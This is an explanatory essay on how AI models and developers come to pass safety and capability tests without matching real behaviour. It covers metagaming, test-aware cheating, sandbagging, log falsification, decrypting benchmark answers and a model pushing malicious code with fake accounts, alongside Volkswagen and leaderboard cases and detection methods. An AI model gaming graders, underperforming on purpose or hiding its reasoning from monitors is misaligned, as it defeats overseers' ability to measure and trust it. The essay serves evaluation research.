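A model can also learn to think about tests when its developer isn't training it on behaviour. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI studied a part of its o3 model's training that rewarded only capability and included no alignment scenarios. During this stage, the share of behaviour-test runs in which the model said it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The share stayed at zero on capability tests.

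The researchers also tracked a broader habit they call metagaming, in which a model reasons about grading or oversight outside the scenario it has been given. Metagaming increased on both kinds of test, even where the reasoning got no longer, so extra length doesn't explain the increase. Thinking about how a task will be graded probably helps a model score well on many tasks, so training that rewards high scores would encourage it.

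OpenAI compared o3 at a late point in this training with the released version, which had also been through safety training. It used scenarios from earlier work with Apollo Research on scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of unintended aims. In one, the model records values above a permitted limit and can falsify the log. In another, it learns that doing well on a set of questions will cause it to lose abilities or prevent its deployment, and it can answer badly on purpose.

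| Scenario | Metagaming, before → after | Misbehaviour, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Answering badly on purpose | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

OpenAI says the strong result in the log scenario may be a real success, but that the model may instead have learned to stop writing down its thoughts about oversight. The researchers can't yet tell which explanation is right. Results in the second scenario got worse over the same period, so whatever improved the log result didn't make the model behave better everywhere.

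Models may also learn about tests from their pretraining data. In *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, Cam (2026) proposes filtering out descriptions of specific evaluations, training environments and oversight methods from this data, but admits that the case for doing so rests mostly on intuition and conceptual argument. The survey *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* also lists limiting such exposure as a possible remedy.

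### Cheating on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Coding allows a clearer comparison between tasks like those in training and other tasks. A model that can't solve a programming problem may cheat, for example by writing code that recognises the visible tests and returns the expected answers. In the Opus 4.5 system card, Anthropic reported cheating rates on problems from its training distribution, chosen because earlier models had often cheated on them. It also reported rates on problems it had designed to be impossible, where a model can only give up or cheat.

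| Model | Problems from the training distribution | Impossible problems | Impossible problems, with an instruction not to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 14% | 80% | 45% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6% | 30% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1% | 53% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 55% | 35% |

From Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5, cheating disappeared on the familiar problems but fell by less than a third on the impossible ones. That gap alone doesn't prove overfitting, because a model has more reason to cheat when a problem is impossible. The ranking of the three newer models is stronger evidence, since Haiku 4.5 cheated most on the familiar problems and least on the impossible ones without the instruction. A developer who used the familiar problems to choose between them would have picked the wrong model for a user whose tasks sometimes can't be done.

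In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong user peralice (2026) described a similar pattern in a much newer model. On a benchmark of honeypots that peralice's group is developing, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs overall and hardly ever in most environments. The next best model, Claude Opus 5.5, cheated about three times as often. But on an ordinary programming task with a flawed grader, Fable 5.2 exploited the flaw, and it seemed to lie and exaggerate about as much as Opus 5.5. The work took a couple of days and used only one ordinary task for comparison, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the findings hold up, Fable 5.2 is much better than Opus 5.5 at avoiding honeypots but not correspondingly more honest.

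There is also evidence that training against known failures can carry over to real use. After incidents with a long-running model, OpenAI paused the model's internal deployment and built evaluations from the failures it had observed. OpenAI found that improving the model's performance on these evaluations led to safer behaviour in production. It also rebuilt its monitoring and changed the model's training, so it is hard to say how much each change contributed. But these evaluations had a clear advantage over invented workplace scenarios because they were based on the kind of work the model was doing.

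### Worse behaviour in evaluation than in production

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied six models at OpenAI on long tasks in which an agent runs into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and must decide what to do. All six made the right decision less often in evaluations than in comparable production situations. If developers were simply fitting models to tests, the models should have behaved better in evaluations.

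They then found that telling an agent it was in an evaluation made no significant difference to its success rate. Telling it what the evaluation measured raised the rate substantially if the description was correct and lowered it substantially if the description was wrong. The gap between evaluation and production was also largest for the models that most often guessed the objective wrongly. For example, an agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might push past a warning that it would respect when working for a customer.

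Other experiments also suggest that a model's behaviour depends more on what it infers a test is for than on whether it recognises the test. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, on a set of safety prompts. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated the prompt as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it treated the prompt as a test of its limits. This is mainly a correlation, since the model is also more likely to treat more dangerous-looking prompts as tests of its limits.

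The results of peralice and of Hsu and Arnesen seem to conflict but may be compatible, because peralice's experiment hinted at the objective as well as revealing the test. Adding a single line to the start of one honeypot cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The line described the environment as part of a benchmark that "measures agent behaviour".

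Apollo Research and OpenAI designed a stricter experiment, which the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体 describes in *当AI学会“看人下菜碟”* (2026). They trained two copies of a model on invented documents that gave them opposite beliefs. One copy learned that the company's leaders valued honesty but the automated grader rewarded finishing the task, even by lying. The other learned that the leaders wanted the task finished but the grader rewarded honesty. Each copy then promised a supervisor not to edit a certain file, but could finish its programming task only by editing it. A version of o3 from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. In both cases it mostly did what it believed the grader rewarded, even though it believed the leaders wanted the opposite. Such a model can pass an honesty test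 without valuing honesty, as long as it guesses correctly what the test rewards.

Hsu and Arnesen's result complicates the simple account of overfitting but does not refute it, because overfitting concerns how much training improves behaviour in each setting, while the gap they found is between levels of success. Suppose training raises a model's success rate from 40% to 80% on a test and from 85% to 87% in production. The model still does worse on the test than in production, but training improved its test result by 40 points and its real behaviour by two. To detect this, a developer needs figures for both settings before and after training. The comparison also depends on the production decisions being as difficult as those in the test.

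A developer could also close the gap between the test score and the rate in production by making the test's purpose clearer. But the score might then stay high even if a later model behaved worse in production, because the model could infer the desired behaviour from the test's wording. Making the test resemble ordinary use avoids this problem. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that models showed awareness about as often in simulated deployment as in production, which wasn't true of traditional evaluations.

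### Penalties on written reasoning

Much of this evidence comes from what models write while they reason, and training can make that reasoning unreliable. OpenAI warns that training against a model's written reasoning may make the model better at avoiding detection. For example, if a developer penalises shortcuts only when the reasoning mentions them, a model that takes a shortcut earns more reward by not mentioning it.

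Anyone who measured cheating by reading the model's reasoning would see an improvement, even if the model took as many shortcuts as before. This would be overfitting to a monitor, and a developer could cause it by mistake, even if the model had no plan to deceive anyone.

Measures of evaluation awareness could be affected in the same way. If a developer penalised a model for writing that it was in a test, the rate of voiced awareness would fall and might no longer indicate whether the model noticed tests. How to interpret a low rate therefore depends on how the model was trained. Anthropic stated that reinforcement learning for Opus 4.5 did not reward or penalise the content of the model's reasoning. Earlier in training, however, the model had learned from reasoning written by previous models, and could have picked up their habits of expression.

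### The developer's part and the model's

In some cases it is fairly clear whether the developer fitted the model to the test or the model gamed it. Anthropic chose to train Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios close to its honeypots, and to leave such scenarios out of Opus 4.5's training. By contrast, Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes gaming by the model. In some runs of BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure information on the web, Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. A model can do this even if its developer never tuned it for the benchmark.

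More often, the developer's overfitting and the model's strategy are mixed. A developer that rewards good behaviour in contrived scenarios also rewards whatever thoughts lead to it, including the thought that this must be a test. The model then uses that recognition in later tests, although nobody intended to teach it. Whether this looks like overfitting or strategy depends partly on whether one looks at the training or at the model's behaviour. Anthropic found no evidence that Sonnet 4.5 intended to fool its evaluators, and suspected that recognising a test brought its ethical principles to mind. Even if that is right, the score overstates how well the model behaves when it does not suspect a test.

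A dispute between Anthropic and AISI shows how hard it can be to tell whether a model has improved or has recognised the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes an AISI evaluation in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to get a real software developer to accept malicious code and used fake accounts to apply pressure. Both organisations found it the most aggressive model they had tested, and newer models behaved better. They disagree about whether the newer models did so because training had improved or because they realised they were being evaluated. Either would produce a better score, so repeating the same evaluation can't settle the dispute.

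A scenario that models can't distinguish from real work would help, but evaluators don't yet know how to build one for the most serious kinds of misbehaviour. Souly and colleagues made a close imitation of Anthropic's coding tool and gave it ordinary tasks taken from real use. Models did little better than guessing when they tried to tell the imitation from the real tool, and the best was right 62% of the time. But when the tasks offered a chance to sabotage safety research, the models found them more test-like than real use. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* likewise found that open-weight models' awareness of being tested depended on how plausible the task was, not on how realistic the scenario looked. A better simulation can't fix this problem if models almost never meet the task in real use.

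## What companies have done when a known test mattered

It is hard to prove from scores alone that a company deliberately fitted a product to a test. Volkswagen is the best-documented case, because researchers could drive the same cars outside the laboratory and the company admitted what it had done. The AI cases are milder and more disputed, and they concern leaderboards and benchmarks rather than tests that decided whether a model was safe enough to release.

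### Volkswagen's diesel cars

The US rules for selling cars resemble a requirement that an AI model pass an evaluation before release. As the California Air Resources Board explained in *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, every car sold in the country needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and manufacturers must certify that their cars meet the emissions standards. Laboratories measure emissions on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a car run at speed while staying in place.

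A car's software can recognise a dynamometer test fairly easily. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) says that software that does this typically looks for the test's steering and timing patterns. On rollers, a car can cover miles while its steering wheel hardly moves, which almost never happens on a road.

Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche installed software that detected when a car was undergoing an emissions test and turned the emissions controls fully on only during the test. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the cars met the standards in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides in normal driving.

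More laboratory tests of the same kind wouldn't have revealed this, because the software would have detected those too. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road, in a study commissioned by the International Council on Clean Transportation and published in May 2014. The EPA issued a notice of violation in September 2015. Electronic Design's *EPA alleges carmaker used software to circumvent emissions testing* reported that roughly 482,000 cars in the US were affected and that Volkswagen had admitted using the software. In June 2016, the Justice Department announced that the company would spend up to $14.7 billion to settle the allegations.

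In 1998, seven makers of heavy-duty diesel engines reached settlements worth more than a billion dollars over charges that they had cheated on federal emissions tests, according to Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. Their software let trucks pass the tests and then emit up to three times the legal limit on the highway. The penalty did not end the practice. The laboratory tests stayed predictable, and Volkswagen used similar software to get its cars from model years 2009 to 2015 through them.

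### Llama 4 on LMArena

LMArena is a website where people compare answers from two AI models and vote for the better one. It turns the votes into a ranking called Chatbot Arena, which AI companies often cite when they launch a model.

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. It had entered a version called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" on the LMArena leaderboard, where that version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. The Maverick that people could download was a different model. It ranked 32nd after LMArena added it, according to a social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

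LMArena responded within days by publishing more than 2,000 of the comparisons, with prompts, answers and votes. The comparisons show what Meta had changed. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the experimental model's answers as consistently longer, more heavily formatted and full of emoticons. LMArena said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena also changed its policies to prevent similar confusion.

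Meta had some defence, since the model's name contained the word "experimental" and the rules did not specifically forbid customised models. When reporters asked, Meta replied that it experimented with all kinds of versions and that this one was optimised for chat. But heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that Meta did not say the results differed from those of the freely available model.

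The customisation may not have been overfitting. LMArena measures which answers people prefer, so if people prefer long, cheerful answers, Meta had built a model that was better by that measure. The rank misled readers because they took it to describe a model they could use. A safety score from a more cautious configuration than the released one would mislead in the same way, even if every published number was correct.

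### Testing many variants in private

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reported another way a company could improve its rank. An audit of comparisons sampled from Chatbot Arena found that companies could test several unreleased model variants at once under anonymous names, without having to release any of them or reveal afterwards whose they were. LMArena had no officially stated policy allowing this.

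Meta tested 27 such variants in March 2025 alone, just before it released Llama 4. It tested another 16 on LMArena's separate leaderboard for images, for a total of 43. Meta, Google and Amazon made the most private submissions. According to a simulation in the paper, the lead could plausibly change hands quickly if companies tested variants in parallel and aimed for the highest score. In one real example, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3 reached the top on the same day.

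A company can use private testing to learn what voters like and train the next variant accordingly, or it can publish the variant with the best, and probably luckiest, score. We can't tell from the count of 27 how much Meta gained in either way. Some of the variants may have been different sizes of model, or prototypes that Meta never considered for release, and the same rules applied to any rival that wanted to submit as many.

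The more useful finding for safety testing may be that outsiders could count the variants, because every variant had to answer questions from the public. When a company runs its own safety tests on 27 variants, there is no such public record, so readers of the system card will know about the other 26 only if the company mentions them.

### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

In November 2024, the research organisation Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. In December, OpenAI reported a record score on it with its new model o3. Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark only after OpenAI reported that score.

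In January 2025, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* stated that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the problems and solutions, apart from a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose its involvement, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about it. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share them with anyone else.

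The contract's published terms didn't prohibit OpenAI from training on the problems. In comments on the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to. OpenAI denied using FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on the held-out problems.

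Epoch responded to the dispute with a held-out set of 50 problems. OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions, so Epoch could test models against answers that no AI developer had seen. This was an improvement, but *bruce's Shortform*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that Epoch staff had been describing the set as an additional safeguard before it existed. The set was also only partly held out, since a company that has the questions can see which areas of mathematics they cover, or pay mathematicians to solve them.

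There is no evidence here that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, and the time between the benchmark's creation and o3's announcement was short. But the episode made it harder for outsiders to tell, because they had only a verbal agreement to go on. A high score meant much less if OpenAI had broken its promise. A regulator would be in the same position if a developer owned the questions and answers to a safety test and promised not to use them.

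### Two setups for ARC-AGI-3

A company can also raise a score by changing the harness, the software around the model that controls what it remembers between steps and which tools it can use.

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, tries to prevent overfitting to the puzzles themselves. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the earlier benchmarks in the series, says the foundation reports top scores only on puzzles it hasn't published. The foundation's standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface.

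OpenAI objected to this harness in July 2026, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the record once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

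ARC Prize replied that it left provider-specific settings out of its official scores to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI argued that ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex use both settings, so the higher score was closer to what customers would get. Both arguments are reasonable, because comparing models fairly and estimating what customers will get are different goals. By September, ARC Prize had decided to report results from both kinds of setup, as it explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

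The difference was still large for newer models. The figures below for the November and October models come mainly from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the provider |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

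ARC Prize's results table gives Fable 5.2's score as 97.7% without labeling the setup, which was presumably an adapted one. If so, the choice of setup changes which company is ahead. GPT-6.2 Astra has the best score in the right-hand column, while Fable 5.2 leads by almost 11 points in the other column.

Comparing scores from different setups can also exaggerate progress. The same table lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 99.95% for GPT-6, a rise of 92 points in two months. On the standard setup, the score rose 55 points, from 7.8% to 62.7%. The other 37 points came from the change of harness.

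OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra used the higher figure, 99.9%. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised the company for basing its claims on that number, but noted that ARC Prize had published both scores on the day of the launch.

### Ferrara's definition of a defeat device

In emissions law, software like Volkswagen's is called a defeat device. Ferrara, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, proposes using the term for AI systems that behave better in tests than in use. Under this definition, a system contains a defeat device if some measurable feature of its input, π, meets three conditions:

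- **A detectable difference.** π is more common in tests than in use, or less common.
- **A concealed change.** The system behaves differently depending on π, and neither the system nor its operator discloses that π triggers the change.
- **A favourable gap.** The average result on the test's stated criterion, φ, is better in tests than in use, so that E_test[φ] − E_use[φ] ≥ Δ for some Δ greater than zero.

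The stated criterion is whatever counts as passing, which may differ from what the test's designers wanted to measure. The definition therefore covers sandbagging, in which a model hides a dangerous ability and gets a low score. If a low score leads to approval, the gap between the model's score and its actual ability is still in its favour.

Ferrara doesn't count a safety filter that openly refuses a request as a defeat device, because the filter conceals nothing. Ferrara also excludes a model that merely does worse on unfamiliar inputs, because it isn't reacting to a particular feature that separates tests from use.

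Ferrara applies the definition to Volkswagen and Llama 4 but not to the other three cases. Applied to all five, it gives these results:

| Case | Detectable difference | Concealed change | Favourable gap | Defeat device? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | The car was on rollers | Yes | Up to 40 times the limit on the road | Yes |
| Llama 4 Maverick | The question came from LMArena | Partly | Second place against 32nd | Yes, according to Ferrara |
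| Private variants on LMArena | None needed | No | Possible, through selection | No |
| FrontierMath | None shown | None shown | None shown | Only if a model had learned the problems |
| ARC-AGI-3 | The harness differed | No, both were public | Doubtful, since products use similar settings | No |

Llama 4 is harder to classify than Ferrara suggests. Meta disclosed that the leaderboard model was experimental, but not that the public would get a different one. The definition also describes a single system that changes its behaviour, whereas Meta had two models. It fits only if "Maverick" means the whole product, with one version answering the leaderboard's questions and the other serving everyone else.

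The definition leaves out selection among private variants. Suppose a company tests 27 variants, none of which can recognise a test, and releases the one that scored highest by luck. That model behaves the same way everywhere, but its score is still too high, and searching for a hidden switch would not reveal the problem.

In another respect the definition is very broad, because it doesn't require intent. Ferrara counts contamination as a defeat device because a model does better on questions it has memorised, even if nobody meant it to see them. Models that refuse AdvBench requests because of their alarming wording seem to qualify too, since real attackers have little reason to use such wording and nobody disclosed that the refusals depended on it.

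That breadth is useful to an evaluator who only wants to know whether to trust a score, but it is a problem if "defeat device" makes people think of fraud. Ferrara partly intends that association, arguing that the term's legal history makes such gaps look like possible violations. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to recognise a test, whereas a developer whose refusal training relied too heavily on certain words may have made an ordinary mistake. The two cases need different responses, and an investigator can't tell from a behavioural definition which one has happened.

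### From leaderboards to safety gates

Volkswagen's position was the closest to that of an AI developer facing a capability threshold, because it needed a low reading before it could sell its product. Companies on LMArena or ARC-AGI-3 want high scores, but they also gain from a particular result and know in advance how the tester will measure it.

A low score is easier to produce than a high one. OpenAI needed both a very capable model and a favourable harness to reach the top of ARC-AGI-3, but it could have got a low score with the same model just by using a less favourable harness. Suppose ARC-AGI-3 measured a dangerous ability and the threshold was 80%. GPT-6.2 Astra would be well below the threshold on the standard setup and far above it on the adapted one. A developer that wanted the lower rating could choose the standard setup and truthfully defend it as the neutral option that treats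 every company alike. Reducing the model's reasoning time would widen the gap further. At its "low" reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% on the standard setup and 98.0% on the adapted one.

Safety evaluators should insist on testing a model with the settings that would look like unfair special treatment on a leaderboard, provided that customers will have those settings too.

Developers don't always have a commercial reason to want a low score on a dangerous-capability test. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra advertised the model's 100% on ExploitBench alongside its results in mathematics and science, though the ExploitBench score was also relevant to its Critical rating. Customers pay for cyber skill, so a developer that hid it would lose a selling point. Developers are probably more tempted to score low on abilities that few customers want, such as knowledge of how to make weapons,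 or when a higher rating would lead to safeguards that annoy many ordinary users.

Outsiders can also check leaderboard scores and car emissions more easily than dangerous-capability results. Anyone could download the released Maverick, and users noticed within days that it didn't have the chatty style of the version on LMArena. West Virginia University's researchers could test Volkswagen's cars without the company's help. An outsider who doubts a dangerous-capability result usually can't repeat the test, because the public version of the model has safeguards that the tested version lacked.

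None of these cases, and none of the 30 in Ferrara's collection, shows a company deliberately gaming a test that decided whether an AI model was safe enough to release. Ferrara classes 11 of the 30 as engineered by people rather than emerging in training. Four of the 11 concern political censorship, and three are models that researchers built or altered to study hidden behaviour. Only the Llama 4 case involves a company that entered one model in a test and released another. The closest examples from safety testing could have innocent explanations. For instance, Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling its honeypots, and disclosed this itself.

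This is only weak evidence that deliberate gaming hasn't happened. Ferrara picked cases to illustrate categories, with no more than two for each combination of trigger and behaviour, and doesn't present the collection as complete. The history of emissions testing also suggests that gaming can stay hidden for years. Volkswagen had been selling the affected cars for about seven years when the EPA issued its notice, even though the agency already knew the method from the truck-engine cases and anyone with the right equipment could have tested a car on the road.

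## How outsiders can check whether a pass is specific to the test

Researchers at West Virginia University exposed Volkswagen by measuring the same cars under conditions that the software didn't treat as a test. An evaluator can similarly change an AI model's test in a way that shouldn't matter and see whether the result changes. Some of these checks need only ordinary access to the model, but others need transcripts or training data, which the developer usually holds.

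### Known and freshly written items

The most direct check is to write new items of the same kind as the old ones and compare the scores. A safeguard tuned to the known items will probably fail more often on the new ones. On a dangerous-capability test, where a developer may want a low score, the warning sign is a higher score on the new items.

In a well-known early example from 2024, researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI, wrote GSM1k, a set of new school math problems meant to match the GSM8K benchmark in style and difficulty. Some models did noticeably worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time did about equally well on both sets.

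The comparison is fair only if the new items are as hard as the old ones. *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) accepts a new set only if four statistical tests all fail to find a difference between it and the original. The researchers built such a set for part of TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. When they ran twenty models on it, they found that scores on the original were inflated. This standard is useful but not conclusive, because a test on a small set can easily miss a real difference.

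Suppose a safeguard fails on 4 of 200 known prompts and 14 of 200 fresh ones. Under a rule that allows five failures, it passes on the known set and fails on the fresh one. The failure rates are 2% and 7%, a gap of 5 percentage points. The standard error of the gap is √(0.02 × 0.98/200 + 0.07 × 0.93/200), or about 2 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 1 to 9 points. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, though the true gap could be quite small.

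The fresh prompts may simply be harder. To find out, the evaluator can run a reference model that can't have been tuned to the known set, such as one finished before the set existed.

| | Failures on 200 known prompts | Failures on 200 fresh prompts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested model | 4 (2%) | 14 (7%) | 5 points |
| Reference model | 10 (5%) | 12 (6%) | 1 point |

The reference model does only one point worse on the fresh prompts, so the best estimate is that about four of the five points are specific to the tested model.

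That estimate is uncertain because the reference model's gap has a margin of error too. If the two models' failures are unrelated, the 95% interval for the four-point difference runs from about −2 to 10, which includes zero. At the same failure rates, the evaluator would need more than 450 prompts in each set to exclude zero. Comparing the models prompt by prompt may narrow the interval, to about 1 to 7 if their failures overlap as much as possible. Evaluators need the result for each prompt to do this, because totals like those in the table don't show how much the failures overlap.

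Even a larger sample wouldn't prove that anyone tuned the model. An older reference model may have different weaknesses, and the fresh prompts may happen to hit a weakness that the tested model has always had. Using several reference models makes this less likely. The people writing the fresh prompts also shouldn't try them on the tested model and keep only the ones that work, because that would create a gap even if nobody had tuned the model.

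Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, found a much larger gap in real safeguards. He tested ten guardrail models, which are classifiers that try to block harmful requests before they reach the main model, on 1,300 prompts from public sets and 145 new ones. The accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, while that of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by only 6.5 points.

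With 145 prompts, the margin of error is about 8 points, so chance can't explain a fall of 57 points, but a difference in the kind of prompt might. Many of the new prompts presented harmful requests as academic research or corporate work, while most of the harmful public prompts were jailbreaks that people had already collected. The public prompts also included several hundred harmless ones, whereas all but 10 of the new prompts were harmful. Young suggests that the public prompts had contaminated the training data, but Qwen3Guard may just have learned to catch familiar jailbreaks and not harmful requests that sound professional.

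Granite's small gap shows that the new prompts weren't 57 points harder for every guardrail. Granite isn't a proper reference model, though, because nobody established that IBM had kept the public prompts out of its training. A small gap also doesn't make a guardrail good. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B was one of two models that sometimes wrote harmful content instead of classifying the request.

### Reworded and altered items

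Writing new items takes a lot of work, so evaluators often change existing ones. For the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic altered 100 items by hand from CharXiv Reasoning, a benchmark of questions about charts in scientific papers. The changes gave each item a different correct answer but kept the difficulty about the same. For example, "second-highest" might become "second-lowest" in a question about the lines on a chart.

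Mythos Preview, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the altered questions than on the originals. Anthropic concluded that contamination was unlikely to have contributed meaningfully to its model's score. That is reasonable, since a model that relied on memorised answers should have done worse on the altered questions. But since all three models did better, the altered questions may have been a little easier, which could hide a small memorisation effect. A difference of a few points would also be hard to detect with only 100 questions. The other companies' models are imperfect comparisons because CharXiv is public and they may have memorised parts of it too.

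An altered test item still has whatever the evaluator left unchanged from the original, so a model that had learned a lot about a particular chart could use that knowledge on both versions of the question. Rewording can also change too much. Removing the alarming words from an AdvBench request, for example, could make the request less clearly harmful.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses variants to measure how reliably models do easy tasks. The benchmark, which Google released in November, has 544 text and image prompts. One task is to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families, each with an original question and three variants with different wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

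Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The five best answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. When a model had to be consistently right across repeated runs and the variants in a family, those five averaged 85.8%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

This drop isn't evidence of overfitting. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent mistakes, would get four questions in a row right only 89% of the time, even if nobody had tuned it to any test. The researchers also chose their original questions partly because at least one of five existing models had got them wrong in four attempts, so the set focuses on known weak spots. To look for overfitting with such families, an evaluator would publish one question from each family, wait for new models, and check whether they improved more on the published questions than on the other three in each family.

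The consistency score is still useful for safeguards, because attackers can try again in different words. If a safeguard blocks each of four wordings 97% of the time, and its failures are independent, at least one wording gets through about 11% of the time.

### Searching the training data

If test items are in the training data, a search may find them. Some benchmark makers put a canary string, a unique code, in their files so that developers can find and exclude those files. In its risk report for Mythos Preview, Anthropic says that it used canary strings to exclude public sets of alignment tests from training, and that it built no near-copies of its alignment tests for training.

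Canary strings don't help when someone copies the questions without the string, or when the benchmark itself draws on public material. Anthropic searched its training data for distinctive CharXiv answers and found most of the question-answer pairs, even though it had filtered out the benchmark's images. The altered questions suggested that this contamination had made little difference to the score, so a search needs to be combined with another check.

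For MMMU-Pro, which contains exam-style questions with images, Anthropic couldn't do the second check. Many of the images were in the training data because textbooks and homework sites had reused them. Only a few questions involved charts that Anthropic could easily alter, and testing just those would have skewed the result. Anthropic therefore left the benchmark out of the system card. Omitting a score that nobody can interpret is defensible, but a developer could give the same reason for dropping an unfavorable result. Because Anthropic explained its decision, readers can at least ask for the missing score.

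Outsiders can rarely search a developer's training data, but they can remove what a model needs to solve a task honestly and measure how often it still answers correctly. Anthropic tried this on BrowseComp, whose questions normally require long web searches. Without tools or a separate reasoning stage, Mythos Preview still got 24.0% right, compared with 86.9% in the full test. Some of those answers came after long, genuine deduction. Among short transcripts, 15.1% of answers were correct, which Anthropic considered a better upper limit on memorisation.

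Finding no test items in the training data doesn't rule out overfitting. The search can miss translated or paraphrased items. It also can't detect whether a developer repeatedly adjusted its training until the test result improved, because doing so doesn't add the items to the data. To detect that, outsiders would need a record of how often the developer ran the test and what it changed afterwards.

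### Reading transcripts

A transcript records what a model wrote and did during a test, and may show that the model reached a correct answer the wrong way. Anthropic looked for memorised solutions in three versions of SWE-bench, in which models fix real bugs in published software. In one problem, Mythos Preview worked out and tested its own solution, then at the end wrote the exact helper functions used in the official solution.

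Anthropic had a Claude model compare every solution with the official one and estimate the probability that the solver had memorised it. The model checked for signs such as identical code where other approaches would have worked, or the same unusual comments, and ignored similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A simpler program checked for copied comments. If any attempt at a problem looked suspicious, Anthropic removed that problem for all the models being compared.

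Nobody knows the right cut-off for such a probability, so Anthropic tried the whole range. At a cut-off of 0.7, the filter removed 8% to 15% of the problems in each benchmark, and Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6, which had been about 9 to 24 points, shrank by at most 3.5 points. Memorisation therefore doesn't explain most of the improvement, provided the auditor caught most of the memorisation. It could miss cases where a model remembered the idea behind a fix but wrote its own code. Anthropic also saw signs that Mythos Preview had memorised some of the harder problems, because its score held steady when they were put back, while the older models' scores fell.

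This method works for long answers with distinctive details. It would be much less useful on a refusal test, since a refusal learned from the test's own prompts can look like any other refusal.

Transcripts can also show that a model exploited a loophole. This is gaming by the model, though the model may learn it from training on tasks with badly designed graders. Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), say a model cheats if it exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the task works, in a way that makes the result invalid. Under their definition, the model doesn't have to break a stated rule or know that it is doing anything wrong.

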